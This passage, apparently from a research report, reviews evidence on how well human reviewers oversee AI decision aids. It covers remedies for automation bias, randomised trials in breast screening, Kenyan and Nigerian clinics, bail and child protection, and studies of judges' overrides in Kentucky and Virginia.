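One difference is how much thinking the forcing added. Someone who saw the food suggestion at once could accept it without studying the plate. Physicians who saw the software's answer first still went on to look at a recording of the heart, so many of them were probably already thinking the case through without being forced to.

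The errors also differed in how easily people could check them. The food AI always erred by failing to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, so a person who had already noticed the pasta could see that it was missing from the AI's list. A physician who disagreed with the heart software's one-word answer could replay the recording but had nothing new to examine, and the software's advertised accuracy gave her a reason to doubt herself.

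Finally, the groups were so small that a moderate benefit could have gone undetected. Schlicker and colleagues think forcing might work better with other tasks, with more information about the patient or with training for the oversight role.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs were least effective for people with a low need for cognition.

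How much a first judgement helps also depends on the person's own ability. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians without AI advice chose the best treatment in only 47.1 percent of 225 decisions on difficult cases. In such cases, doctors who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice will often be comparing that advice with their own mistake.

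A 30-second wait on each of 500 cases would also take more than four hours of an eight-hour day. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. A designer would then have to predict which cases those are, which is the same problem that limits selective automation.

### Explanations that persuade and explanations that help

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help reviewers find the flaws in bad recommendations, as they are meant to. They used three tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

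*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) argues that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of reading. In five experiments, 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. How much they overrelied on the AI depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money they could earn. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the maze.

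In a maze, for example, finding the exit may take several minutes of dead ends, but anyone can trace a proposed route and see if it runs through a wall. If the explanation is a long list of turns, checking it may be as tedious as solving the maze, and a person might as well trust the answer or ignore it without checking.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled if an explanation helps only when it makes an answer easier to check than to work out, and when wrong answers fail the check. Suppose a bank's software recommends rejecting a loan and highlights "income" and "length of employment". The loan officer learns what influenced the recommendation but not whether the applicant would repay. If the software instead shows that it read a monthly income as an annual one, she can spot the mistake in seconds.

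Later research supports this distinction. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) reviews follow-up work and reports that showing which features influenced an AI raised acceptance without improving decisions. Explanations that used similar examples did improve decisions, because readers could draw their own conclusions from them.

Even so, people do not always make an easy check. In the food experiment, anyone who compared the AI's list of ingredients with the picture could see every error the AI had made. People who saw the list at once were still right on only 8 percent of the meals the AI got wrong. They may have needed a reason to check, which forcing partly provided. The maze experiments suggest that money can also provide one.

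Readers can take a citation as a sign that an answer is good instead of using it to check the answer. Lumbroso describes research in which sources that readers could check helped them tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. But *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that 46 physicians followed the model more often when it gave a citation, whether it was right or wrong. When their own answer was wrong and the model's was right, they switched to the model's answer 34 percent of the time without a citation and 77 percent with one. When their own answer was right and the model's was wrong, they kept their answer 92 percent of the time without a citation and 35 percent with one.

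When advice came with a citation, the rate at which physicians deferred to it rose from 34 to 77 percent for correct advice and from 8 to 65 percent for wrong advice. The gap between these rates shrank from 26 points to 12, so the citations mostly made the physicians more compliant. The questions with citations may have differed in other ways, and the estimates for wrong advice are imprecise. Still, looking up a paper can take longer than answering a medical question from memory, so a citation may often fail to meet the condition about effort.

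The model was right often enough that the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent with its help. A hospital that measured only accuracy would have little reason to worry about the citations and would notice the damage only if the model got worse.

A designer could also show part of the AI's solution and leave the person to finish it. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but were less effective than complete ones. Explanations may help even less when the advice is unfair. According to *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), earlier research found that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model's errors.

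### Confidence signals and warnings

A confidence signal is meant to show reviewers which recommendations need close checking. If it works, they spend more time on the doubtful ones and less on the rest, so they can catch more errors without becoming more suspicious of everything.

Simply showing people the AI's confidence has had little effect. In the food experiment, one group saw a message with the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure, and did not do significantly better than people who saw only the explanation. According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis also found no significant benefit from confidence scores on average.

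A more elaborate signal did better in a randomised trial with 72 physicians. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave the physicians six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which they could consult or ignore. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. All the physicians had AI training, which meant at least ten hours of instruction on language models, according to FindATrial's *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*.

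Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, which was meant to set their expectations. The second was an accuracy score for each case and a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. Reviewers scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which physicians had seen the cues.

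Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be trivial or large. In the same research group's 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered scores by 14 points. The cues might recover about half of such a loss, but this is only a rough estimate because the two trials used different models and physicians.

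We can't tell from the overall score how the cues helped. If they made no difference when the advice was sound, they must have raised scores by about 15 points in the three cases with errors. But a green light could also have persuaded some physicians to use good advice that they would otherwise have ignored. Both effects are useful, but only the first makes physicians better at catching the AI's errors. The trial also tested the two cues together, so either one might account for most of the improvement.

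The traffic light may have looked more effective than it would be in practice because the researchers planted the errors in the recommendations. Three other models, which had no information about the planted errors, had a good chance of detecting them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the cause may be a misleading detail in the case that leads the other models to the same mistake. The light would then be green beside a wrong answer, giving the physician one more reason to accept it. A hospital could check for this by running the raters on mistakes the system has actually made before showing the light to anyone.

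A general warning is simpler because it needs no second model. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples with a biased AI, and concludes that warnings reduced how much of the bias people picked up. One experiment tested the effect of describing the AI's accuracy in different ways, such as stressing how often it is wrong. However, the warning in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment did not stop professionals from using the discriminatory software. Reviewers also cannot learn from a general warning which recommendation to doubt.

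### Evidence without a recommendation

A hypothesis-driven design can avoid anchoring people on the AI's answer by not giving one. The software helps them examine the evidence for and against each possibility and draw their own conclusion. Benk and Miller imagine a forensic analyst who explores ambiguities in the data this way, and a colleague who instead reviews a suggested match with the supporting passages already highlighted.

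Their word-puzzle experiment compared five groups. One had no AI, one explored the evidence without a recommendation, and one received only a recommendation. The fourth received a recommendation with an explanation, and the fifth received a recommendation with tools for exploring alternatives. Each participant did ten practice puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

Recommendations left accuracy about the same but lowered the threshold for saying that a theme was present. Benk and Miller measured this threshold with the criterion (*c*), which is positive if a person leans towards "no", negative if they lean towards "yes" and zero if they lean neither way. They estimated it at 1.16 for people without AI, a strong lean towards "no". A recommendation alone lowered it by 0.19, and one with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring evidence without a recommendation lowered it by 0.09,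 which could be due to chance.

For someone with a sensitivity of 1, a fall from 1.16 to 0.97 would raise the share of real themes reported from 25 to 32 percent, and the share of false ones from 5 to 7 percent. Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias. But people with recommendations still leaned towards "no", just less strongly, and whether that is worse depends on the task. Saying "yes" more readily would be alarming if it meant accusing a suspect, but might be welcome if it meant ordering a second scan.

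The case for the hypothesis-driven design is weaker than the contrast suggests, because the difference between a fall of 0.09 and one of 0.19 could be due to chance. The experiment provides clearer evidence that recommendations shift the threshold than that removing them prevents the shift. The participants were also members of the public solving puzzles. Those who knew more about such puzzles solved them better, but their thresholds were no different.

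People took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence without a recommendation, compared with 28.9 seconds when they received only a recommendation. Over 500 cases, the difference would be nearly three hours. Accuracy was the same, so the extra time is hard to justify unless the organisation cares a great deal about the kind of error people make or wants them to keep practising.

### Training and practice

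Training should raise sensitivity by teaching reviewers what the AI's mistakes look like. The course that physicians took before the 2025 trial did not fully protect them, and how much it helped is unknown. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes research on the risks of AI use in medical students' early training as limited, and reports a pilot that combined a lecture on AI's abilities and limits with a diagnostic exercise using a chatbot.

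Practice with feedback may be more promising than lectures. In Benk and Miller's experiment, every group was better at telling real themes from false ones after ten puzzles with feedback, and the group that explored evidence without a recommendation improved most. No group practised without feedback, so repetition alone may explain the improvement. Feedback was also associated with better use of advice that came with explanations in the experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed.

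A practical course would therefore let reviewers work through past cases and see at once which of the AI's mistakes they had caught or missed. The cases should include many that the AI got right, or trainees may simply learn to object. The organisation needs confirmed answers for these cases, and it has to prepare new cases when the software changes, since a new version may fail in different ways.

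### Planted test cases

Airports give screeners this kind of practice while they work. Software adds a weapon's image to the X-ray of a harmless bag and records whether the screener reports it. A hospital could do the same by occasionally inserting a case with a known answer and incorrect AI advice.

Planting errors among the cases makes it much easier to measure how many errors reviewers catch. If a reviewer handles 500 cases a day and 2 percent of them are planted errors, she will have seen 200 planted errors after 20 working days, enough to estimate her catch rate to within about 7 percentage points. If the AI has a 1 percent error rate, an auditor who rechecked 1,000 ordinary cases would find only about ten AI errors with which to assess her.

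Planting wrong recommendations might also keep reviewers alert, because more of their doubts would turn out to be justified. In the earlier example, only about 7 percent of the reviewer's doubts were justified. Planting enough errors to raise the share of wrong recommendations from 1 to 3 percent would raise that figure to about 20 percent. Bainbridge's objection to artificial failures still applies, since staff may lose trust in the system. Telling them after each planted case that it was a test might limit the damage.

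*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) comes close to such a test for AI advice. In it, deliberately misleading recommendations reduced non-experts' accuracy on an art task from 51 to 34 percent and professionals' accuracy on a skin disease task from 51 to 44 percent.

The professionals did much better than the non-experts by that measure, keeping a correct initial answer 85 percent of the time when the advice was misleading, compared with 67 percent. But when their initial answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched only 10 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for the non-experts. Much of their resistance to misleading advice may have been a reluctance to take any advice. Within the art task, too, people who did better against misleading advice tended to do worse in the 19 cases where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42).

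A manager who ranked reviewers only by how many planted errors they caught would therefore tend to reward people who ignore the AI. The test set should also include correct recommendations with known answers, so that the manager can count false overrides. The experiment measured how people respond to bad advice, but did not test whether regularly planting errors makes them better at spotting it.

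If a reviewer accepts an error planted as a test, the software must stop the decision before it affects a patient or applicant. Planted errors must also resemble the AI's real mistakes, or staff will learn to recognise the tests.

### Comparing the remedies

Most of these remedies take up reviewers' time, and researchers often measured the benefits over a few dozen cases or fewer. An organisation that adopts one should test it on its own cases, with right and wrong advice in realistic proportions.

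| Remedy | What it improves | What it costs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing | Resistance to wrong advice, but not overall accuracy in the food task | Time; a more complex system; possibly more false overrides | Mixed: one clear benefit with lay people, failures with physicians and in psychiatric risk decisions |
| Explanations | Error detection, if checking is easier than doing the task and people bother to check | Reading time; more acceptance of wrong advice when people do not check | Fairly strong that explanations can mislead; moderate for the condition under which they help |
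| Confidence signals | Diagnostic reasoning when half of the advice was wrong | Extra models to rate each case; false reassurance if they share the AI's errors | One randomised trial with a wide margin of error; little benefit from simpler signals |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Possibly a steadier threshold for saying "yes"; no gain in accuracy | About two-thirds more time per case | Weak: one experiment with word puzzles |
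| Training with feedback | Possibly the ability to tell right advice from wrong | Staff time; past cases with confirmed answers | Weak: no direct comparison with untrained reviewers |
| Planted test cases | Measurement of errors caught and, with correct cases included, of false overrides | Time spent on test cases; safeguards to stop planted errors taking effect | Promising as a measure; untested with AI advice, in the experiment above, as a way to keep reviewers alert |

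## Randomised trials in hospitals, courts and welfare agencies

Most of the experiments so far used prepared cases, so a wrong answer harmed no one. In a randomised field trial, people do their ordinary work, and chance determines which workers or cases get the AI's help. The decisions have real consequences, and the AI makes errors at its natural rate. Researchers can also follow what happens to the patients or defendants afterwards, which matters because a reviewer could correct many errors without making patients healthier, for instance if most of them would have recovered anyway.

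In field trials, researchers can't plant dangerous advice in a real patient's record, and they often never learn what the right decision was. Where the law requires a person to decide, a trial also can't include a group in which the AI decides alone.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could select the scans that need a second radiologist. Researchers recruited 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned half to standard screening and half to screening with the software.

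In the AI group, commercial software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. Some of these are cancers the radiologists missed, and others are new. The final results appeared in January 2026. The figures below come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) and from epocrates, a medical reference service. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share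 of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

| | One or two readers with AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | about 81% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With about 53,000 women in each group, these rates amount to roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Chance could easily produce a gap of 11. The researchers set out to show that the AI arrangement was not appreciably worse than two readers, and they did. News reports of a 12 percent reduction make the result sound more certain than it is. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16 percent fall in invasive interval cancers, which is based on even fewer cases.

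The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it comes mainly from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers. The published rates imply about 338 with AI and 262 without. Even if the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would have been 78 percent. Finding more cancers early benefits these women if treatment then helps them, though some of the extra cancers might never have harmed them.

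Radiologists in the AI group also had 44 percent less reading to do. The routing rule would produce about the same reduction if a tenth of the scans scored 10, since radiologists would then make 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45 percent fewer.

In MASAI, the software changed how much attention radiologists gave each scan, but a radiologist still read every one, so this is a mild form of selective automation. The trial therefore doesn't show that software could clear low-risk scans alone. It also had no group with a single radiologist and no AI, so it can't separate the effect of the software's marks from the effect of changing which scans got a second reader. The comparison doesn't show how often radiologists rejected a wrong mark either.

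### Software that checks the clinician in Kenya

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician decides first and software then checks the decision. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. A tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, reads the patient's record each time the clinician finishes a section. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that she can ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that she must acknowledge, but she can do so without changing her decision.

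In Michigan Public (2026), a clinician named Njeri credits the tool with prompting her to refer a child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. "That child would have just gone home," she says. A single case shows that the tool can help, but not how often it does.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised evaluation, which it describes as a quality improvement study. Penda randomised clinicians rather than patients, giving the tool to half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Some clinicians left before the start, leaving 57 with the tool and 49 without it. The rollout ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025 and covered nearly 40,000 visits. The main analysis period began on 1 March.

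A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians who had the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Roughly 49 percent of visits with the tool still had a treatment error, compared with 57 percent without it.

The alerts alone achieved little at first. The software also ran silently for clinicians who were not shown its alerts, so the researchers could compare how many visits in each group ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first weeks, 35 to 40 percent of visits in both groups did. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against colleagues. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among the others. This pressure probably made good advice more effective, but it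 could also lead clinicians to accept a wrong alert to protect their ranking.

A green light did not reliably indicate correct care. The physicians found treatment errors in 34 percent of visits with a final green light for treatment. A clinician who took the light as approval would risk omission errors.

The physicians saw only the records, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be better writing rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

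*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second trial at Penda, which ran from April to July 2025 and was designed to measure patients' outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimated failure rate was lower with the AI, but the uncertainty range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

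Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from this trial. They rated 92 percent of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4 percent as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed only 20 percent of the alerts, partly followed 57 percent and did not follow 23 percent. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28 percent of cases. Underreliance was evidently the main problem. The sample included just 42 bad alerts, so it provides little evidence about how well clinicians recognise bad advice.

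### Do health workers filter out bad advice?

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read a language model's comments and then revised the plan. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Every patient therefore provided a comparison with and without AI, and the health workers' plans never affected treatment.

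The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and said the advice was helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes also preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The advice led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for urinary tract infection and anaemia that came back negative.

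The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient, and the health workers followed about a third of them. They did only slightly better than chance at choosing the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's. This is evidence against the claim that a person in the loop catches errors in individual cases, at least when that person has limited training. The health workers said they would normally have referred 77 percent of these patients to a physician. The result is also a reason for caution about the first Penda study, because its ratings relied on notes alone.

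### A bail score in Wisconsin

At a defendant's first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge can release the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or demand cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Researchers randomly chose the hearings in which the judge received the recommendation.

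Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, slightly updated from the data Imai and colleagues examined in 2023. They wanted to count two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for someone who then offends or misses court, and cash bail for someone who would have done neither. They could observe only the first kind, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

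Random assignment solves this problem when comparing the judge with and without the score, which ordinary court records can't do. It makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, so both contain about the same number of people who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to more of these people in one group, he must be demanding unnecessary bail from fewer of them. An invented example with 1,000 defendants in each group shows how this works:

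| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then trouble | 150 | 130 |
| Signature bond, no trouble | 600 | 610 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 260 |

With the score, the judge makes 20 fewer mistakes of the first kind. He also gives signature bonds to 10 more people who cause no trouble, so he must have demanded unnecessary bail from 10 fewer. That is 30 fewer mistakes in total, although nobody knows how many of the bail decisions were wrong. If *B* is the number of bonds followed by trouble and *G* the number without trouble, the change in total mistakes is:

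(*B* with score − *B* without) − (*G* with score − *G* without)

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, judges told defendants their scores and this changed how the defendants behaved.

No defendant's bail depended on the score alone, but researchers can still set limits on how well the score would have done. When the judge and the score agree, they are right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the comparison. In 21 percent of the cases in which the judge did not see the score, the judge gave a signature bond and the score favoured bail, and the outcome is known. The outcome is uncertain only in the 9 percent in which the judge demanded bail and the score favoured a bond. In a simple version of the method, researchers assume first that all of these defendants would have caused trouble and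 then that none would. The true difference between judge and score must lie between the two results.

In the real data, seeing the score did not significantly change how often the judge made mistakes. His decision matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases when he had not seen it and 76 percent when he had. Following the score alone would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and new violent crime than the judge made, partly because it more often recommended bail for people who would have caused no trouble.

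For these two outcomes, the judge's decisions were therefore better than the score's recommendations, but the judge did no better with the score than without it. Grimon and Mills, whose own trial comes next, point out that this evidence concerns a single judge. But *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Counting mistakes also gives unnecessary bail the same weight as a new violent crime, which few courts would accept.

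### Child-protection teams in Colorado

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, a team of about five social workers has minutes to decide whether to send an investigator. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether a risk score helps with this decision in a Colorado county. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and included 4,681 children. For randomly chosen households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would remove the child from home within two years.

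The score summarised the family's history with the agency and did not reflect the new allegation, which only the team knew about. It did not recommend a decision. Managers had trained the teams not to rely on it alone, because a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires an investigation even if the family has no history. Teams consulted the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions for which they had it.

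Children in the group with the score later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17, though this could be due to chance (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the same group (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds in advance but not the method of combining them, so the evidence is promising but not conclusive.

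The teams investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate more of the high-scoring children, so they did not achieve this result by obeying it. But the children they chose not to investigate came to less harm when the teams had the score, which suggests that the teams got better at recognising who was safe. Teams with the score also recorded custody, siblings and recent changes slightly more often in their meeting notes. Grimon and Mills think the score may have spared teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the new allegation meant.

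The trial also provides some evidence on fairness. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children at a rate about 60 percentage points higher than other children. With the tool, the rates were similar. Only 170 of the children were Black, so the size of this change is very uncertain.

Grimon and Mills conclude that the teams with the score did better than either the teams or the score would have done alone. They had to simulate the results of using the score alone, because the law did not allow a trial group in which no person made the decisions. The simulation assumes that the agency investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, and its other assumptions favour the score. Under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the teams with the score had slightly better results for children's health than the score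 alone, but the difference could be due to chance. The case for keeping people is stronger on fairness, since the score alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than teams without the score did.

### What the trials test

The person had a different job in each trial, so the results don't answer a single question about humans in the loop.

| Trial | The person's role | Claims tested | Result |
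|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Reads every scan, while software decides who gets a second reader | Improvement, compared with two unaided readers | No worse on interval cancers; more cancers found with less reading |
| Penda Health (Korom and colleagues; Agweyu and colleagues) | Decides first, then responds to alerts | Improvement; case errors only in part | Better records; no clear benefit for patients |
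| Dane County | Decides with or without a recommendation | Improvement; case errors | No improvement; the judge was better than the score on two of three outcomes |
| Grimon and Mills | Decides in a team, with a score that leaves out the new allegation | Improvement; fairness | Fewer signs of harm and a smaller racial gap, both uncertain |

In the two most encouraging trials, in Sweden and Colorado, the software had a limited job and people did work that it did not do. This might be a better use of AI than asking a person to approve its answers. But the trials also differed in task, staff and technology, so they can't establish that the division of work caused the better results.

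A person held formal authority in all four settings, but the main comparisons were of errors, harm and workload. These comparisons don't show whether that person could explain or reverse a decision, so they don't test answerability.

None of the trials separately measures how well reviewers notice a malfunction either. Researchers would have to make the system unreliable for some cases and compare how people responded, which would put patients or children at risk. The nearest equivalent was accidental and occurred at Penda, where the software often responded too slowly to be useful in the first weeks and red alerts did not always appear. Penda's staff discovered the slowness when they watched clinicians at work. During this period an infant with low oxygen levels died after the software had generated several red alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician ever saw them.

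## Records from systems in use: overrides, approvals and time per case

Few organisations run a randomised trial of their decision support, but most systems keep a log. The log usually records the recommendation, the person's decision and the time of each, so it shows how often staff override the software and how long each decision takes. Logs also cover real decisions, and many more cases than most experiments.

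Logs rarely show what the right decision would have been. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a 2018 case in which a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail of $7,500 for a man arrested on drug, gun and traffic charges. He could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial, so nobody can know whether he would have come to court if the judge had released him. Random assignment got round this problem in Dane County, but ordinary logs have no randomly assigned groups to compare.

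Time per case is ambiguous too. A long review may mean that the reviewer thought carefully or was interrupted. A very short one is more informative, since an insurer's doctor who signs off a hundred claims in ten minutes can't have read them. But some cases can be decided well in seconds.

The most useful studies of records therefore rely on natural experiments, in which something such as a new law, a cut-off in a score or a software fault changes the advice without changing the cases. Researchers can then see what people did differently.

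### Bail in Kentucky

Within 24 hours of an arrest in Kentucky, a court officer phones a judge and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge takes a few minutes to decide whether to require money bail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines these decisions from 2011 to 2013, when officers gave each defendant a score from 0 to 24 for the risk of missing court or being rearrested. Judges heard whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more), but not the score itself.

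In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider the risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that judges usually overrode the recommendation to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The median judge followed it for only 37 percent of these defendants, while some judges followed it for more than 70 percent and others almost never did. If every judge had always followed it, the share of these defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. Instead, it rose by four, from 63 to 67 percent, and within a couple of years it had fallen below its starting point.

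Albright found that the recommendation had a large effect on judges' decisions. She compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk cases, for which the law recommended nothing. Relative to the high-risk cases, release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from a starting level of 31 percent. The overall release rate may have moved less because some defendants had previously gone free by paying bail.

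Some of the 15 points may have come from judges hearing risk levels they had previously skipped. To separate that effect from the recommendation's, Albright compared defendants who scored just below and just above the boundary between moderate and high risk. After the law took effect, those just below the boundary were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Before the law, when the two groups had different risk labels but neither had a recommendation, the difference was 6.5 points. The recommendation therefore seems to account for about six points. After adjusting for judges who had not been using the risk levels, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased release without money bail by 30 to 40 percent for cases near the boundary.

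Albright's explanation for why a recommendation would matter to judges who already knew the risk level is that it protects them from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the legislature's recommendation. In line with this, leniency also rose by about 15 points for people with a minor charge and no risk factors, even though judges would have learned nothing new from their risk level. But judges may also have felt that they should respect the legislature's wishes, and court records can't show which motive mattered more.

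Legislators also contributed to the high override rate through their choice of cut-off. About 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only about a third without money bail. To match existing practice, the law would have had to recommend release for scores below 4 instead of below 14. With that cut-off, the same decisions would have produced far fewer overrides. Many of the overrides were therefore disagreements about how much risk to accept, and are weak evidence of whether judges trusted the prediction.

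Uneven compliance can also widen racial gaps, even when a rule gives the same advice for the same score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises an earlier study of Kentucky bail decisions by Albright, which found that the racial gap widened after the state introduced its risk assessment reform. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

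### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's courts use a risk score later in the process, when judges sentence people for drug, theft or fraud offences. The state adopted it in 2002 to identify the quarter of nonviolent offenders least likely to reoffend, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail to alternatives such as probation. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended it. The strictest judges diverted about 20 percent, and the most lenient almost 70 percent.

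Again, the advice had an effect despite the overrides. Offenders who scored just low enough for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges also gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, so overall incarceration did not fall. If judges were now locking up the people most likely to commit new crimes, fewer people should have reoffended, but there was no robust evidence of this.

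Judges departed from the tool's recommendations partly because they also cared about how much punishment a defendant deserved, which the score did not measure. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. Use of the tool increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who gave a lenient sentence to a 19-year-old with a high score may have accepted the prediction and still thought that a teenager deserved less punishment, but in the log this looks like a failure to use the evidence.

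Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in the published version of *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, estimate that following the tool strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for young defendants. Whether the judges' overrides improved sentencing therefore depends partly on how one weighs those two results.

The 2019 analysis found no evidence that the tool changed racial gaps in sentencing statewide, though it could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences. The gap widened in the courts where judges responded most to the score. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

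### How good judges' overrides are

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated how often judges who overrode a bail algorithm predicted the defendant's behaviour better than the algorithm did, which the Kentucky and Virginia figures do not show. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of them did worse than it, and most did no better than if they had picked cases to override at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

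The better judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to highly salient events, though the evidence for these explanations is only suggestive. The spread between judges is a reason not to assess human review by its average performance. A court with a few very good reviewers and many poor ones might gain more from identifying the good ones than from telling all of them to follow the tool more often or less often.

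### A hotline that showed the wrong scores

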